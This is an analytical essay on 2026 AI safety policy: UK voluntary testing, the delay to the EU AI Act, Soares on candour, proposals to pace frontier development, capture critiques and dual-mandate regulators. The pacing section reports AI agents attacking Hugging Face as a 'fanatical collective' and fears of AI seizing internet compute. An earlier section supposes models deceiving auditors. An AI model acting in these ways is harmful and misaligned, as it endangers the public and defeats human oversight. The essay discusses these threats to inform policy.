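A dedicated law looks further away because the government intends to seek an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to win international support for this agreement, a "Manchester Compact", in 2027. It would cover human control, incident reports and independent checks, EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports.

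On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British law might lead to the country losing access to frontier models, and that legally requiring independent tests before release would be counter-productive. He said no country could pass such a law alone. In *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, Constantin (2026) reports that officials also feared losing the institute's early access to American systems. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm.

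Reynolds's argument combines two risks. One is that companies would stop selling their best models in Britain. A company would do that only if the law cost it more than its British customers were worth. It is hard to believe that a duty to publish a plan or report an incident would cost that much, but more plausible that a rule that could delay every release by months would. The other risk is that companies would stop showing unreleased models to the institute. This risk is greater because they do so voluntarily and most of them are outside British jurisdiction. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. That is true, but this power may not make up for losing the chance to see a model months before it goes on sale.

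The pro-innovation approach created an institution whose success has become a reason not to legislate, because a law might endanger its valuable early access. The arrangement therefore stays voluntary, and companies keep making more voluntary promises. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that accepted ten "Dumfries House Principles" in early December, after a meeting with King Charles. Google had not signed the Paris Call a month earlier.

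### The EU's AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The EU legislated first. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, its vice president Margrethe Vestager said that on AI "trust is a must, not a nice-to-have". This was the argument about trust and markets. Another attraction was that one set of rules would let a company sell in every member state. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its stated purposes include protecting people and promoting the uptake of AI.

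One part of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or helps doctors diagnose patients. Another covers general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law normally identifies as those trained using more than 10²⁵ operations, have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code explaining how to comply, but Meta refused.

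By then the economic argument had turned against the law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws, and said it would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states settled the terms of the AI part in May 2026:

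- Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- Rules for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
- Providers of AI systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to make AI-generated content detectable by machines.
- A new ban covers AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also starts on 2 December 2026.

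The delay was partly about competitiveness, but the technical standards were also late, and enforcing the rules without them would have left businesses unsure how to comply. The new ban shows that the negotiators were willing to add a restriction when they agreed on a specific harm.

The EU delayed its rules for high-risk AI, which are the ones the trust argument supports best. Hospitals that want certified software to read scans, for example, now have to wait until 2028. The EU kept the original dates for the duties on frontier models, which mostly protect people who are not customers. One likely reason is that the frontier duties apply to few companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules apply to thousands of European businesses that could complain to their own governments.

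Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the frontier duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

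### What lasted

Institutions lasted best, provided their governments were willing to rename them. Britain's institute has survived a change of governing party and a change of name. The international network of safety institutes, which ten governments and the EU agreed to create at Seoul (Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 2024), is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The signatories of the Paris Call gave it a role in making test results comparable. Both names have dropped the word "safety", but the testing continues. Researchers with unusual expertise are useful to a government whether it cares most about catastrophe, cyberattacks or growth.

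Britain's £100 million in funding paid for staff and tests that continued after the ministers who approved it had left office. The summits created no common fund for safety, and the largest sums announced at the Paris summit were for building AI.

Of Britain, the EU and the summits, only the EU has produced binding duties on frontier developers. British ministers promised such duties, then decided they were too risky to adopt alone, and the governments at the summits never tried to agree on any. The EU's duties have survived a serious campaign to simplify the law, though the Commission has had the power to enforce them for only four months. European legislators also used opportunity-focused messaging, so the messaging doesn't explain the difference. They wrote the duties into law before competitiveness became the dominant concern, and changing them afterwards required the agreement of the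 Parliament and most member states, whereas British ministers could abandon their promised law by not introducing the bill.

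## What is lost when safety is presented as pro-innovation

British ministers appealed to growth to promote AI safety, but concern for growth later became a reason not to pass a safety law. Presenting safety as pro-innovation can have drawbacks like this even where it wins votes. Critics argue that it misleads people, rules out stronger measures and makes a bill look like a favour to industry. It may also lead legislators to give a regulator two conflicting jobs.

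### Candour about the main reason

Some advocates of AI audits think AI may well kill everyone. If one of them tells a senator only that audits will help hospitals choose software, the senator will not learn how much danger the advocate thinks the country is in, even if every word is true. Nate Soares made this kind of objection in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the piece and campaigns against building superintelligence. Soares criticises advocates who talk about a milder subject, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, instead of the one that worries them. He argues that listeners can often tell that something is missing, and that the milder subject takes attention away from the real problem.

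Soares's main example is SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. He had advised its drafters to say much more explicitly that AI threatens human extinction, and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. He thinks politicians instead saw the bill as an attempt to control an ordinary young industry. JD Vance, for instance, said regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents". Soares argues that people who really expected extinction would hardly ask for annual reports, so such a modest request looked "fishy". But he describes the bill as more or less a reporting requirement, which fits SB 53 better. SB 1047 would also have banned the release of unreasonably risky models.

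A friend of Soares who helped write SB 1047 drew the opposite lesson, that a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares admits that the veto fits both views. In the comments on the essay, a reader called Buck asked which opponents would have supported a stronger bill. Soares replied that he remembered expecting a blunter bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he allowed that this could be hindsight. If that expectation was right, candour can lose a bill votes in the short run, and advocates have to decide whether a better debate is worth the lost votes.

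Soares's evidence that people will accept a blunt message comes from the endorsements he and Eliezer Yudkowsky sought for their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the seven or so national security professionals they asked, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That response is impressive, but the group was small, and most elected officials declined to comment. None of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public. The signatures ControlAI collected from British lawmakers are better evidence, although the statement they signed also mentioned growth.

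A larger test of candour came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or a calculated attempt to use fear to market the company. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). The warnings helped to start that month's bipartisan work in Congress, but not everyone trusted the speakers, and candour may work better for people who have nothing to sell.

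The best reply to Soares is that people often have several reasons for wanting something, and it is normal to stress the one that matters most to the listener. A doctor may tell a smoker how much money quitting would save. This isn't deceptive, because the smoker already knows that smoking causes cancer.

One way to separate fair emphasis from deception is to imagine that the senator later reads everything the advocate has written about AI. If the advocate's main reason for wanting the bill would surprise the senator, the advocate has misled them. The advocate must also believe the growth claim as stated. Someone who thinks audits will do little harm to innovation can't honestly say that audits will speed it up.

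An advocate could pass this test by saying that the main worry is losing control of AI, that audits would also help hospitals, and that the senator is welcome to support them for that reason alone. Soares would probably accept this. He told readers that an advocate can state a belief plainly, offer to explain it, and meanwhile "work together in areas where our interests overlap". His own test is stricter, because the speaker must also convey how serious the danger seems to them. Someone who thought disaster was likely would fail it by mentioning extreme risks only in passing and calling them unlikely. A legislator who sincerely cares most about growth can pass either test without mentioning extinction.

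Giving both safety and innovation as reasons for a rule can still confuse people. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers complain about AI executives alternating between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces". Executives have a harder task than most advocates because they are selling the product they call dangerous. An advocate can say without contradiction that a rule prevents a disaster and has a useful side effect.

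### When a safety measure slows growth

Suppose a sponsor defends an audit law by saying that it will bring in $3 billion a year in extra sales and cost developers $1 billion. Models then become harder to check, and the cost rises to $4 billion. By the sponsor's argument, Congress should repeal the law. But if the models are harder to check because they have become better at deceiving auditors, the law is more necessary than before.

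This ceiling applies to the growth claim and the low-cost claim, but not to the insurance claim, which allows a measure to cost more as the disaster it prevents becomes more likely. The 2026 debate about slowing AI development shows how hard it is to justify measures above the ceiling without talking about disaster.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that AI might soon automate AI research and then advance too fast for people to understand or control it. "To realize AI's potential", the letter said, society might need "the option to buy time". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to use the tools yet. Although the letter opened optimistically and made a careful request, *Employees at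 the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a news story from ABC7 Los Angeles, described them as urging the government to slow AI down.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's computing power. Slowing down by a year or two would leave time for alignment research. He thought this would have been premature in 2023, when researchers could not have learned much about the danger from the weaker models of the time.

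Amodei's plan had three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. He said a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

That promise covers less than it seems to. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another and both wait three months. The leader keeps its six-month advantage, but every customer gets the next model three months late. Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, even a short delay could mean that many people die who would otherwise have been saved.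 The delay may still be justified, but an advocate who shares his hopes has to acknowledge those possible deaths.

At the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that companies must "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a power to pace the frontier as a whole. Earlier that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had acknowledged that safety advocates had been asking for modest measures that weren't enough because nothing more seemed possible.

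Supporters of a slowdown also appeal to the rivalry with China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that American limits would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to learn from by training on their outputs. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out the more basic problem that nobody has settled what "pacing" means in practice. This lets supporters claim benefits that no actual rule would bring and lets opponents attack rules that nobody has proposed.

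If a sponsor promises to protect the public without slowing innovation, opponents will quote that promise when the sponsor proposes something that does slow it. Defenders of modest, growth-friendly measures can reply that they can change their arguments later. Illinois legislators did this when they took a law that California's governor had promoted as good for innovation and added audits, citing new dangers. Still, it is safer to say from the beginning that this measure slows innovation very little and that a greater danger might justify one that slows it more.

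### Whether a ban helps or hurts moderate bills

The Sanders–Casar bill goes far beyond what can be presented as pro-innovation. Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for a ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, and the United States would seek agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

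The definition in the summary by Sanders and Casar covers AI that already matches human abilities, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and AI that can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". Opponents could plausibly argue that some models on sale already match human abilities widely enough to be banned. Representative Greg Casar described the aim more narrowly at a Politico event in September, where he said, "This isn't a pause on all AI" (White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*).

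A demand like this could make a moderate bill look reasonable, or it could make everyone who worries about AI look extreme. Sociologists call both possibilities radical flank effects. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside funding for moderate civil rights organisations in the United States grew during the 1960s as more radical groups became prominent, which suggests that donors were choosing the moderates over the radicals. Growing sympathy for civil rights may also explain some of the increase.

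Experiments can separate these causes. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published two experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants in total. People supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical one, because the moderate group then seemed less radical. But the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from a radical agenda. Sanders and Casar have a radical agenda but ordinary tactics, since they have only proposed a bill. The experiments therefore give little reason to expect their ban to help moderate bills, although legislators comparing bills may not react like members of the public comparing protest groups.

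Evidence from Congress is mixed and thin. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, according to Common Dreams. It would create only voluntary guidelines for using AI agents. The timing means the act wasn't a response to the ban, but members who wanted something milder could now cite the act as an alternative.

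Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House committee that handles most AI bills, called the idea that China would copy American limits "extremely naive and extremely dangerous". At the same event he credited Obernolte with making a serious proposal and said committee members were studying the FRONTIER Act. The demand for a pause had not turned Guthrie, at least, against the moderate bill. But the House had not voted on that bill by early December, so his remarks don't show that the contrast with a pause helped it either.

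The AI Policy Institute's June poll suggests that moderate measures don't need the contrast with a ban to look attractive. Voters preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban, but they preferred them to no regulation by an even wider margin. The greater risk of using a ban as a contrast may be that it weakens the case for larger measures. When Whitesides calls a ban one side of a "false choice", he may win votes for a monitoring bill but make it harder to argue later that a pause is necessary.

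### The charge of regulatory capture

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people on 30 November 2026, the same day that Amodei proposed his law. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but companies with many small custom models can't. A safety programme costing $20 million a year would take 0.2 percent of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but 20 percent if it earns $100 million.

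Massie also aimed the complaint about technology executives' political money at Amodei, who had promised in a post to push for strong state and federal rules. Massie called for a president and cabinet who would break out of this "doom loop".

Writers on the left have a related worry about AI companies shaping their own regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, says Trump is a fool to think regulation unnecessary but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Karpf adds in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks listen to supervisors because the government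 can punish them.

The charge about startups is fairly easy to answer. The FRONTIER Act and the state laws reserve most of their duties for very large developers, so a startup with $100 million in revenue would not need the $20 million programme. In 1906 the big meatpackers wanted the law to cover their smaller rivals too, and an AI company that campaigned to lower the thresholds would deserve the same suspicion. However, VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. A threshold that answers Sacks's objection may not address that danger.

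Capture can also take a subtler form, in which a rule favors one frontier developer over the others. If every leading developer has to slow down equally, the company in front stays in front, as in the earlier example of a three-month wait. Anthropic could therefore gain from a speed limit even if it never applied to startups. The limit could still be a good idea, but Anthropic's interest in it is a reason for someone else to write it.

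Amodei defends himself partly by citing his record. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it began working with embedded evaluators before any law required them. He also describes a "race to the top", in which good practices at one company attract talented staff, which pushes other companies to adopt them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. These sacrifices would be evidence of sincerity, but the account of them is Amodei's own. They don't show that the rules he wants are the right ones, since a sincere executive can still favour rules that suit the company.

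Anthropic weakened its own case in October. Curi reports that the company published a draft safety bill that defined an AI catastrophe as one causing at least 50 deaths and would override state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed. After a backlash, one of its senior policy officials walked back parts of the bill. The company says it had opposed overriding state laws only in the absence of rigorous federal rules, and California's law uses a similar death threshold. But officials in Washington, some of whom already thought the company had been slow to disclose safety incidents, trusted it less afterward.

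Much of the public is also suspicious of rules that AI companies propose for their own industry. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June. In it, 43 percent said such rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9 percent said mainly to protect the public. Another 15 percent thought the motives were equally mixed, and a third were unsure.

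In the same survey, 89 percent of respondents supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80 percent would let the federal government block a risky one. People can evidently distrust the companies and still want measures that some of those companies support. Respondents had no neutral option on the measures, which probably raised support, and they were not told which companies backed them. A better test would be to describe the same audit bill to everyone but tell only half of them that OpenAI and Anthropic support it.

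Pro-innovation language plausibly strengthens voters' suspicion that AI safety bills serve AI companies. If a sponsor says a bill will help American AI companies and the companies agree, a voter who already suspects this has heard both confirm it. Letters like the one a coalition sent to Senate leaders in September can limit this effect by showing that people without a commercial interest want the same measure.

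### Agencies that promote what they regulate

Lawmakers can also write the promise that safety and growth go together into an agency's legal duties. The best-known example is the US Atomic Energy Commission, created in 1946. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and making sure its reactors were safe.

The US Atomic Energy Commission had strong reasons not to alarm people about reactors it wanted built. In the mid-1960s its experts updated an earlier estimate of the worst possible accident and found that larger reactors could do much more harm. The commission did not release this work until 1973. At hearings that began in 1972, some of its own specialists testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems would stop a reactor core from melting. Critics in and outside Congress no longer trusted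 the commission's assurances.

Congress passed a law in October 1974 abolishing the commission. The following January, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and development. The dual mandate had probably hurt the industry as well as the public, because a regulator that people distrust can't reassure them. But the dual mandate was not the main reason for nuclear power's decline. Rising construction costs and slower growth in electricity use also led utilities to cancel reactors, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island happened under the new regulator.

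The 1926 act created a duty to promote the aviation industry, which passed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On 11 May 1996, a fire in the cargo hold of ValuJet Flight 592 brought the plane down in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Accident investigators partly blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. They had recommended better fire protection after a 1988 fire on another plane, but the FAA had decided that the benefits didn't justify the cost.

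That October, Congress removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties and made safety and security its highest priorities. The agency kept its duty to encourage and develop aviation, and the legislators who wrote the final text did not expect it to work differently. They said they mainly wanted to correct a public perception that promoting aviation conflicted with regulating its safety. The new wording did not guarantee the agency's independence. In 2018 and 2019, two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, and congressional investigators found that the FAA had left too much of the safety certification to Boeing.

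A regulator concerned only with safety can make the opposite mistake and be too cautious, because people blame officials for accidents they allowed but rarely for delaying a useful product. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that its work would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Defenders of pro-innovation messaging can also point out that a bill's sponsor may say audits will help the market without the bill requiring auditors to help it.

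Whether the conflict arises for AI therefore depends on how legislators write the law. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests American models and helps resist foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. An agency with both jobs may be tempted to count a more capable model as a safer one, the confusion that Ren's group called safetywashing. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers over dangerous models to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department exists largely to promote American business. Congress could reduce the conflict by giving those powers to an independent agency, or by requiring the department to publish its testers' findings even when the Secretary disagrees.

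Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat who has also called for an AI pause, is proposing a committee on AI safety modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Newsweek* reports. It would have members from both parties and both chambers. She told *Time* that the country had experience of taking a dangerous new technology and "putting left and right limits around it".

The joint committee had nine members from each chamber and, unlike most joint committees, could send bills to the floor. Its members had years to learn a technical and partly secret subject. A similar committee would help Congress with AI, which few members have time to study. But the joint committee became one of nuclear power's most determined champions, and often pressed the Atomic Energy Commission to develop reactors faster. Congress stripped it of its powers and abolished it in 1977. Slotkin's committee would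 be less likely to become a champion of AI if its job were limited to safety, if other committees kept control of AI funding, and if members served for fixed terms.

### Resilience and institutional reform

Some people argue for AI policy without promising faster growth or protection from superintelligence. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan did so in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They want institutional reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

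Resilience is the ability to limit the damage from an attack or failure and recover from it. A resilient hospital, for example, can keep treating patients after losing its computers, whether the cause was an AI agent, a criminal or a burst pipe. Public funding for resilience places no requirements on developers, so it gives them little to shape in their own favour, and it is still worthwhile if it doesn't increase growth. People who doubt that AI will cause human extinction can also honestly argue for it.

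The argument is harder to turn into a slogan, because it is a case for steady spending on many institutions, with no single event to prevent or market to win. It also covers only some dangers. Local preparations, such as training hospital staff to work without computers, would be of little use against the superintelligence that Soares fears.
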